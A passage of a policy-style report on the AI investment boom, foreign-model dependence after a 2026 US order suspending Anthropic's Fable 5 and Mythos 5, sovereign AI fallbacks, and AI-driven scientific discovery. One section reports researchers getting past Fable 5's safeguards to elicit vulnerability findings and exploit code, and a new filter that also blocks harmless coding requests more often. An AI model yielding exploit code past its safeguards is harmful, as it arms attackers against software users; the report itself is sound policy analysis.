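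A collapse would therefore do limited damage in this model. If construction stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, far short of a recession. But Furman warns in *What If?*, a companion page, that the model represents the financial system poorly and tends to show small responses. A banking crisis or a rush to sell assets could make the damage much worse.

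Imports also spread the exposure to other countries. The United States now spends about 1 percent of its GDP, or more than $300 billion a year, on extra imported equipment. A sudden stop in that spending would hurt the foreign companies that make the equipment. Taiwan, for example, has no frontier AI company but is heavily exposed to the American boom because it makes the best chips.

### The autumn falls and the growth of debt

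The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, 2026, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. On December 4, the Nasdaq closed slightly below its November 5 level.

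These falls are much smaller than the collapse in Furman's simulation. He calculates that seven companies account for about 40% of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release, and that their combined value has more than tripled. A share that tripled and then fell by a quarter would still be worth 2.25 times its starting price.

Debt could make a larger fall more dangerous. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest cloud data centres, will need $2.9 trillion for computing between 2025 and 2028, and that outside investors will provide more than half of it. Much of this outside funding will be loans. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI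 Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

Some of the debt is hard to see. Meta sold 80 percent of Hyperion, a $30 billion data centre project, to the investment firm Blue Owl. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, and Meta will rent the site on a series of four-year leases starting in 2029. Meta can leave at each renewal, but if the site then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. For now, neither the future leases nor this guarantee appears on Meta's balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that hyperscalers have about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion is off their balance sheets.

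With debt at 90 percent of the project's value, a fall in value of just over 10 percent would leave the site worth less than the loan. The lenders would then rely on Meta's rent and guarantee, which Meta could probably afford for one site. The risk is greater if demand for AI drops and many tenants leave at once, because every site would sell for a low price and the guarantees would all fall due together.

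Central banks have become more worried, though none predicts a crisis. The Bank of England said in November that the boom supports global growth but makes the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. It still considers share prices high on some measures, even after the autumn falls, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reports. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that current valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. It also points to circular financing, such as when a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. Such deals make it hard to tell how much demand comes from other customers.

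### Does the boom weaken the leader?

A boom in one sector can weaken the rest of an economy before any crash. The United States is close to full employment, so data centres compete with other projects for builders, electricity and credit. To contain inflation, the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would, which discourages house building and other investment. When the boom ends, the rest of the economy is less able to make up for the lost activity.

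Some of the figures fit this argument. Private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, according to Furman. Over the past year, factory construction fell 22 percent and office construction 13 percent. But other causes, such as tariffs or weak demand for offices, could explain much of this. A crash would also free workers and lower interest rates. The exposure is more serious if the government comes to believe it can't let a leading AI company fail. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that such a company could weaken the government's ability to protect national security.

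Optimists reply that investors can lose their money while the country keeps what they paid for. Railways continued to carry goods after their owners went bankrupt, and the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s later carried much of the internet's traffic. Engineers who have built and run large data centres would keep their skills if they could find similar work.

Chips are the weak point in this argument. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, with about $2.6 billion going to the building and power connections and $5.6 billion to computing equipment. Buildings and power lines can last for decades. The hyperscalers' accounts imply that their property and equipment last about seven years on average, but the IMF (2026) thinks the most advanced chips could be obsolete within two. After three years, the campus's computing equipment would be worth $3.2 billion if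 it lost its value evenly over seven years, but nothing if it lasted only three.

The IMF calculates that if all the hyperscalers' equipment had a three-year life, their operating profit would fall by more than 9 percent of revenue and their debt could rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. It considers this a business risk for the companies, not an imminent threat to the financial system.

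Obsolete chips lose value because newer ones do the same work faster and with less electricity, but they could still run a hospital's or a university's models. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* points out that if several large AI laboratories failed to meet their commitments, a flood of used chips could push prices down and leave lenders with less. Lower prices would help anyone who needed computing power and had cheap electricity, including buyers in countries that now have very little computing power, as long as export rules allowed the sales.

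## Dependence on foreign models and the withdrawal of access

Export rules can stop a country from using foreign AI models as well as from buying chips. They take effect much faster on models, because a rented model stops working as soon as the provider withdraws access, while chips already bought keep running. A country depends on an AI system when it relies on that system and someone it doesn't control can withdraw or alter it. Buying from abroad creates little dependence by itself. If a bank could replace its foreign model in an afternoon, for example, the seller would have little power over it.

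### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can use ordinary economic ties to coerce others, which they called "weaponized interdependence". Global networks often run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut an adversary off from the network (the chokepoint effect). SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, illustrates both. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

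Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits the same pattern, with a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them as the hub. An AI company can both refuse and read a customer's requests. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that a frontier state could copy sensitive data that foreigners send to its models.

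The comparison with SWIFT has limits. A bank can't easily leave SWIFT because the banks it deals with all use it, whereas a hospital can stop using an AI model on its own if it finds a good enough substitute. An AI supplier's power over its customers therefore depends on how much better its model is than cheaper ones, and shrinks as those catch up.

### The events of June 2026

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations its April preview of Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software security flaws. On June 2 it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, on condition that they met its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

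A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

On June 12, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). The company had no reliable way to check nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

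Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report described in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

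Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it had tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from China. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may have worried more about what a better technique would unlock. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 underneath its safeguards, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats such safeguards broadly.

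The company also objected to the procedure. It said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. The foreign organisations in the Mythos programme waited longer while Anthropic negotiated their access with the government.

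Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly more restrictive product, and they had no part in the talks that led to it.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On June 26, at the US government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026)). The group had about 20 members, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users at home and abroad. OpenAI launched the models publicly on July 9, after the Commerce Department ran more tests and gave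 its approval, according to The Decoder.

A delayed release usually does less damage than a withdrawal, because nobody has built anything on the model yet. The delay matters more when foreign governments need to study the model before criminals or rivals can use a similar one. *Locked in*, a November 2026 report by the British think tank IPPR, says the US government has also asked laboratories to hold back new models from the UK's AI Security Institute.

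### Whether the law protects foreign customers

The order's legal basis was weak. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the bureau that administers the rules had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power to control remote access, which suggests that many legislators think it lacks that power now.

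The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain listed countries, but it applied the order to foreigners from every country. It could argue that giving access to a model releases the technology, because a rival can distil the model by querying it many times. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. Engineers can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, but giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as an export under the rules.

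A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Even if American courts would eventually have struck the order down, a foreign hospital couldn't have relied on them. The department had issued the order in a private letter to one company. The letter required no public notice and took effect immediately, and lawsuits usually take much longer than 19 days.

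### Estimating the loss

A rough estimate of what a cutoff costs needs only three numbers:

$$\text{loss as a share of a year's output} = r \times p \times \frac{d}{365}$$

Here $r$ is the share of output that relies on the model, $p$ is the share of productivity lost in that part of the economy after users switch to the next-best option, and $d$ is the length of the cutoff in days. If 10 percent of output relies on the model, productivity there falls by 20 percent, and the cutoff lasts 19 days, the loss is 0.10 × 0.20 × 19/365, or about 0.10 percent of a year's output. A fallback that limits the productivity loss to 5 percent reduces this to about 0.026 percent.

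| Length of cutoff | Loss without a fallback ($p$ = 20%) | Loss with a fallback ($p$ = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 0.10% | 0.026% |
| 90 days | 0.49% | 0.12% |
| One year | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The 19-day figure comes from a real event, but the other inputs are illustrative and would have been far too high for June 2026. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so most users could go back to the models they had used the week before. Withdrawing every model from one company, or every American model, would do much more damage than the June order did.

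In an economy that produces £3 trillion a year, roughly the size of Britain's, the fallback would save about £2.3 billion in a 19-day cutoff. If a cutoff like this happened every five years, the fallback would be worth paying for as long as it cost less than about £470 million a year.

The formula probably overstates the loss from long cutoffs, because firms adapt. If the fall in productivity shrank steadily to zero over the cutoff, the loss would be half what the formula gives. But the formula can also understate the loss, because firms that have let staff go, like those in Country A, and their customers may keep losing output after access returns.

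The formula also treats all output as equal. A hospital that can't analyse scans for a day hardly changes the national total, but a patient may die. Cyber defence is even harder to include, because a power company that loses its best tool for finding security flaws produces just as much electricity until someone attacks it. Woodward and Rogoyski think a dependent country could lose frontier AI for its own defence while its enemies keep tools nearly as good, by running open-weight models or using ordinary commercial accounts under false pretences.

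### Fallbacks a country can run itself

The cheapest protection is a second supplier and an open-weight model as a backup. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, plus a downloaded model that runs on domestic machines. They also advise testing the switch regularly. An untested fallback may fail because the prompts, software or staff training suit only the original model. In June 2026, the US government similarly told its national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers.

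By one estimate, the computing for government and critical infrastructure would cost a country from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This is well below the £470 million in the example, but it covers only the most sensitive work rather than the whole economy. The best open models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips connected together.

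Kimi K3 also shows that an open fallback can be much less capable than the best closed models. In the British and American tests described earlier, it did not achieve the most serious kind of software exploit on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. A bank that switched from Mythos to Kimi K3 would notice the difference immediately if it used the model to find flaws before attackers did, but might not notice if it used the model to summarise documents.

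Open models also create dependencies. Some licences restrict how the models can be used, and Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military uses. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights once open models become dangerous enough, which would leave countries with fallback models that grow outdated. China could also decide to stop its own companies from publishing weights.

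American policy could also limit the use of Chinese open models. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions, a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the government to defend open models. Two days later, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Restrictions would matter less to a country that had already stored the weights and could run them itself, but it would eventually need newer models.

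### Data centres at home

Many governments are paying for "sovereign AI", which usually starts with data centres on their own territory. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Britain has committed £2 billion to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

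Domestic data centres give little protection against losing access if they run a rented American model. In June, customers lost Fable 5 on every major cloud platform at once, because the order applied to Anthropic rather than to the companies hosting its model. Buying the model through both Amazon and Google therefore gave an organisation no fallback.

The American companies on which governments depend also sell many of the products meant to reduce that dependence. Nvidia offers what it calls "AI Factories" in more than 25 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*. Meinhardt and colleagues studied sovereignty products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. Wright (2026) reports their finding that these products can give a country more control over its infrastructure, data and use of models, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate"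 its dependence on the vendors. Dependence can even deepen, especially when one company supplies several layers of the system. Changing vendors becomes expensive after a ministry has trained its staff and written its software for one vendor's equipment.

The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on sovereign cloud services to rise 35.6 percent in 2026, CIO Dive reports. These services can still benefit customers, because keeping data in their own country, under domestic law, makes it harder for a foreign government to read. They can therefore weaken the panopticon effect while leaving the chokepoint effect in place.

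Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the think tank CNAS, in which about 70 percent of sovereign AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds its own model instead of renting one would exchange dependence on a model company for dependence on a chip company. That may make it more resilient, because a government that can't buy new chips can run its own model on the old ones for years while it looks for an alternative.

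### Guaranteed access and leverage

A government could instead ask the United States to promise continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest agreements like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and compensation if access stops. Negotiating them costs little money, but Washington may ask for political concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a close AI partnership.

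Critics doubt that such promises would hold. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration adopted export rules that gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration cancelled the rules that May, before most of the obligations took effect. The June 2026 order at first made no exception for allies.

Countries faced a similar risk earlier with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and Russia and China built or revived theirs. Together these alternatives cost tens of billions of dollars. Galileo works well, which is an encouraging precedent for independence, but a navigation system, unlike a frontier model, doesn't need replacing every few months to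 stay useful.

A promise is more believable if breaking it would harm whoever made it. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider leverage at a chokepoint valuable in almost every future they examine, and most valuable where the gap between the best models and the rest is large. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, is the obvious example of such a chokepoint. According to the New Statesman (2026), *Europe 2031*, a report by European researchers and investors, argues that Europe will fall behind unless it controls something indispensable in the AI supply chain.

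This kind of leverage works slowly, however, so it is more useful for discouraging a long cutoff than for ending a short one. If the Netherlands blocked sales of ASML's machines to American allies, the factories that already had them would keep making chips for a long time, even without ASML's maintenance. The United States can turn off a model the same evening. Blocking sales would also cost ASML much of its revenue and raise the price of chips everywhere, including in Europe. And ASML already withholds its most advanced machines from China under American pressure, so its home government may not control it as fully as the strategy requires.

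Few countries have a company like ASML, which controls a chokepoint in the AI supply chain. IPPR concludes that Britain is unlikely to control such a chokepoint on its own, even with ambitious reform, and should combine its strengths with those of other middle powers until the group becomes indispensable.

### Building a frontier model

Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries without their own frontier models build them together. They argue that such a country must otherwise choose between "dependency", if it adopts foreign systems, and "weakness", if it avoids them and falls behind. A country that imports closed models can lose access to them, open models lag behind closed ones, and most countries can't afford to develop a competitive model alone. A partnership could share the large fixed cost of training, as European countries did for Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. Each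 member would then pay for its own use, a cost that grows with its number of users.

The proposal projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that its computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. The European Union's commitments of more than €20 billion would roughly cover one such cluster. The projection may already be too low, because Woodward and Rogoyski put a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, and leading laboratories are building sites of that size.

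Europe plans to build up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips. Even all five combined would have fewer chips (about 500,000) than SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone (about 550,000). Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping up would probably take much more investment, but they argue that clever methods can replace some of it, as DeepSeek has shown. DeepSeek is still months behind the frontier, though, and a partnership equally far behind would have spent billions on capability its members could have downloaded free. The money would buy assurance that nobody outside the group could stop the next version.

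Researchers may be easier to find than chips. According to the proposal, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in one. But that count includes people who have already left for American companies, and bringing them home would be difficult. The partners would also have to agree on who may use the model and for what. A member that quarrelled with the others could lose access again, although it would have had a vote on the rules.

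A single country faces the same costs without anyone to share them. Woodward and Rogoyski think no country outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. A national model that trails the frontier is much cheaper, because better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million. India has supported models trained on Indian languages, and several British companies are jointly developing a national open-weight model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer.

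Cheap models adapted to one language can serve people whom the large companies neglect, and they can be decent fallbacks. The IMF staff model of the British economy, discussed earlier, assigns a high value to a domestic alternative, but assumes that it is nearly as good as the best foreign models. A cheap single-language model would probably fall well short of that in fields such as cybersecurity. The case for building such a model also depends on which models the country could download instead.

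### The case that the danger is exaggerated

The United States lifted its restrictions within three weeks and seems to have wanted them to be brief from the start. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote at the time that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Anthropic and OpenAI publicly objected to the limits on their models.

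Most work doesn't need the best model. In a survey of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, nearly half ran most of their everyday AI work on open-weight models. The survey comes from the group that lobbied for open models in July, and start-ups adapt more easily than hospitals or ministries. Still, these companies chose the models for their own products.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that worrying about frontier access may also draw attention away from basic security measures, such as proper login controls and protection against phishing. Woodward and Rogoyski take dependence more seriously, but they also think a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models.

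These arguments are convincing about short interruptions but less reassuring about long ones, because the companies' commercial interests didn't prevent the June order, and a government in a serious dispute might accept losses that it wouldn't accept over a software flaw. Under the illustrative figures above, a 19-day cutoff every five years would cost an average of 0.02 percent of output a year. A year-long cutoff with a 2 percent chance of happening each year would cost an average of 0.04 percent. A single short episode is weak evidence of how likely a long one is, so reasonable governments can disagree about how much to spend.

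### Britain's attempt to price a cutoff

Britain has debated the problem more openly than most countries. In July 2026 the House of Commons science committee criticised the government for having no coherent strategy for its science and technology partnerships (eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*). Computer Weekly reports that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said Britain risked losing access at the whim of its partners unless it had a realistic plan for its own capabilities in critical areas.

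In August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of what losing frontier models would do to Britain's economy and security, according to a Financial Times report described in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026). Officials expected to finish within weeks. It is unclear what they concluded or whether the government has published a figure. A useful assessment would have to establish which organisations rely on which models and how well each organisation works after switching models, which only the organisation itself can test.

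*UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models* (Mills, 2026) reports that Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds warned in a BBC interview on December 6 that if Britain legislated to slow AI development, it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He also argued that no country could pass such a law on its own.

Britain could lose access to foreign models if a company decided that the British market wasn't worth the trouble of complying with regulation, or if the US government retaliated on its companies' behalf. Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union in 2024 because of uncertainty over regulation. But AI companies will accept demanding conditions from a government with enough power over them. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised American officials early access to important new models, staff to help test them and a share of its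 computing power.

The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, thinks Britain has some of that power too. He argues that Parliament can set conditions for selling AI in Britain, and wants to coordinate them with the European Union and other middle-sized powers. He and Reynolds disagree mainly about how much AI companies would give up to keep British customers. If Reynolds is right, dependence already limits which laws Britain can pass. Under the loss formula, the loss from this limit would be zero because the models are still available.

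## Scientific capacity: faster discovery, access and checking

Scientists also rent frontier models, which they use to find proofs, run calculations and understand other people's papers. Losing access would therefore affect a country's universities as quickly as its banks. A country's scientific output is the number and value of the results it produces, while its scientific resilience is its ability to keep producing, checking and absorbing knowledge when a tool disappears or turns out to be wrong.

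A subtle error in a model's calculation is harder to notice than a missing tool. If nobody checks the calculation, other groups may build on the mistake for years.

### Why a tenfold speed-up may only double the pace

Suppose AI takes over a share $s$ of a research project, measured by how long that part used to take, and does it $k$ times as fast as people did. If the stages of the project follow one another, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

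$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Amdahl's law, which computer designers have used since the 1960s, gives the overall speedup when only part of a project gets faster. If AI does 60 percent of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times faster. A project that took 100 weeks now takes 46, and 40 of those weeks are spent on experiments, trials and checking, which are no faster than before. Even an infinitely fast AI would only cut the total to 40 weeks.

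Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, which would produce a century of progress in a decade. Nuclear submarines might then become easy to find before the last of a new American class had deployed. By the formula, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90 percent of the research time, however fast the AI is. Building the sensors and testing them at sea would have to fit into the remaining 10 percent.

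The formula may be too pessimistic because it treats the slow part as fixed. AI can also rule out bad ideas before anyone tests them. If this makes half the experiments and checks in the 100-week project unnecessary, the project takes 26 weeks, which is almost four times as fast.

The formula also applies when a laboratory loses access to its AI. Suppose the people who used to do that 60 percent have left, and the remaining staff do it at half the old speed. Then $k$ is 0.5 and the project takes 160 weeks, much longer than before the laboratory had AI.

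### Mathematics

Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can do much of their checking, so $s$ can be close to 1. In the programming language Lean, they can write a proof precisely enough for a program to verify each step. As one would expect, AI's most impressive scientific results so far are in mathematics.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger grids, too, the two differ only in plus and minus signs. There is a quick way to calculate the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent. The proofs establish that none exists, at least using only addition and multiplication, because the number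 of steps for an $n \times n$ grid has to grow faster than any fixed power of $n$.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound for computing the permanent as $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ steps and OpenAI's as $\exp(\Omega(\log^{5/4} n))$, which is slightly weaker. The best known method takes about $2^n$ steps, far more than either bound, so the minimum number of steps is still unknown. Both proofs come with Lean code, which Aaronson considers a much stricter check than a journal would normally demand.

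On December 4, OpenAI released six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said any space that can be continuously deformed into a four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly, without creases. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the Lean checker accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also describe infinitely many exceptions.

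Companies found several of the year's results with models that the public can't use.

| Result | Date in 2026 | AI used | Open to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and a weakened form of the AES cipher | July 28 | Claude Mythos Preview | No, selected organisations only |
| Fastest possible method for finding minimum spanning trees | November 23 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes |
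| Results on lattice cryptography | November 30 | Unreleased Claude models | No |
| Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | December 4 | Internal OpenAI model | No |

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method of finding one that doesn't rely on chance and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song write that GPT-6.2 Astra came up with all the main ideas for such a method, which they then verified and simplified. So a university group with an ordinary subscription can still solve a famous problem.

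Checking a result is different from understanding it. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has deep consequences for prime numbers, and the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). A person reading 1,000 lines a day would need almost 48 years to finish it. Lean can confirm that such a proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to work out which of its ideas they can use elsewhere.

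*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI published 372 results at once on October 6, and that the next day almost no human had understood any of the proofs. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which sets limits on how well computers can approximate the answers to many hard problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for years. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't follow it without AI, and asked OpenAI's Astra to piece together basic statements from claims scattered through the text. A country that lost access to such models might therefore struggle to understand other people's discoveries as well as to make its own, unless open-weight models are good enough at explaining papers.

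### Physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems collected from experts across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. Many adapt a recent calculation to a new case, such as redoing a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions for four dimensions. Every answer is hard to guess but easy to check. The agents worked without hints, once with web search and once without.

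| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without | Cost per problem with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list price |

Web search made little difference, even though many problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

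Graders at first marked several of Astra's answers as wrong, then discovered that the human experts had made the mistakes. Astra's answers matched the experts' corrected solutions. This is impressive, but the checking has a gap, because graders look again only when the model and the expert disagree. If both had copied the same faulty formula from an old paper, their answers would agree and nobody would notice the error.

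Experts who re-graded leading physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found faulty evaluations, and the best models scored close to the maximum. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, has 63 problems about deriving published results and 43 about what happens when the theory changes. It treats a matching number as insufficient evidence that the argument behind it is valid, and the remaining failures include missing arguments as well as algebra mistakes.

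AI agents hadn't made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics when Chandra and colleagues wrote in October. They suggest this is because someone has to choose a good question and turn it into something one can calculate before there is a well-defined calculation to do. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when they get stuck, and the new problems agents propose tend to dwell on dull details. The researchers admit they can't quantify any of this.

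Their scores give a rough idea of how well physicists would cope with a cutoff. A physicist who lost every American model and switched to DeepSeek would go from 49 correct answers to 27. Chandra and colleagues believe that feedback from a human expert would make the weaker agents substantially more accurate, and some of the weaker models' errors were obvious to an expert. But a physicist who had never done such calculations without Astra would be much less likely to spot them. How useful the fallback is therefore depends on skills that people may stop practising while the better model is available.

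### Laboratories and drug trials

Laboratory research has gained less, and the evidence is older. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered drugs that had completed each stage of human testing by the end of 2023. In phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few to establish much, but the pattern suggests that AI was better at designing safe molecules than at working out what causes a disease.

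Rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has taken longer to test than to design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule, and arrived at a candidate in 2021 after about 18 months. The results of its phase II trial appeared in 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

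Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, four of them before the first human trial. Doing the work of those four years ten times faster would shorten the total to 8.4 years, making development only about 1.4 times faster. Fewer failures in trials would help more. If one in five drugs that enter trials reached patients instead of one in ten, companies would need half as many trials for each success.

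Faster experiments can also produce results more quickly than scientists can check them. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory guided by AI had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had mostly produced compounds chemists already knew, and the automated analysis had misread their structure. Today's AI is much better and might catch such an error, but somebody still has to measure a real sample, because chemistry has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean.

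### Will discovery concentrate where the models are?

Countries with frontier AI companies may pull ahead in science because those companies can use the strongest models months before anyone else, or keep them private indefinitely. The companies also choose which problems to work on, and they may give little attention to a disease that mostly affects poor countries while pursuing a famous conjecture with a clear answer, which makes a good advertisement.

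Everyone else is limited by how much compute they can afford. In July, Anthropic used its restricted Mythos Preview model to attack two encryption methods (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Refining one of the attacks took three days and a billion tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) estimated the cost at about $100,000 per result, more than 40,000 times what Astra cost for each problem in the physics test. A rich university can afford that occasionally, but many others can't. Chandra and colleagues note that theoretical physics has always been cheap compared with experiments, which helped poorer institutions compete. They worry that harder problems will now need more money.

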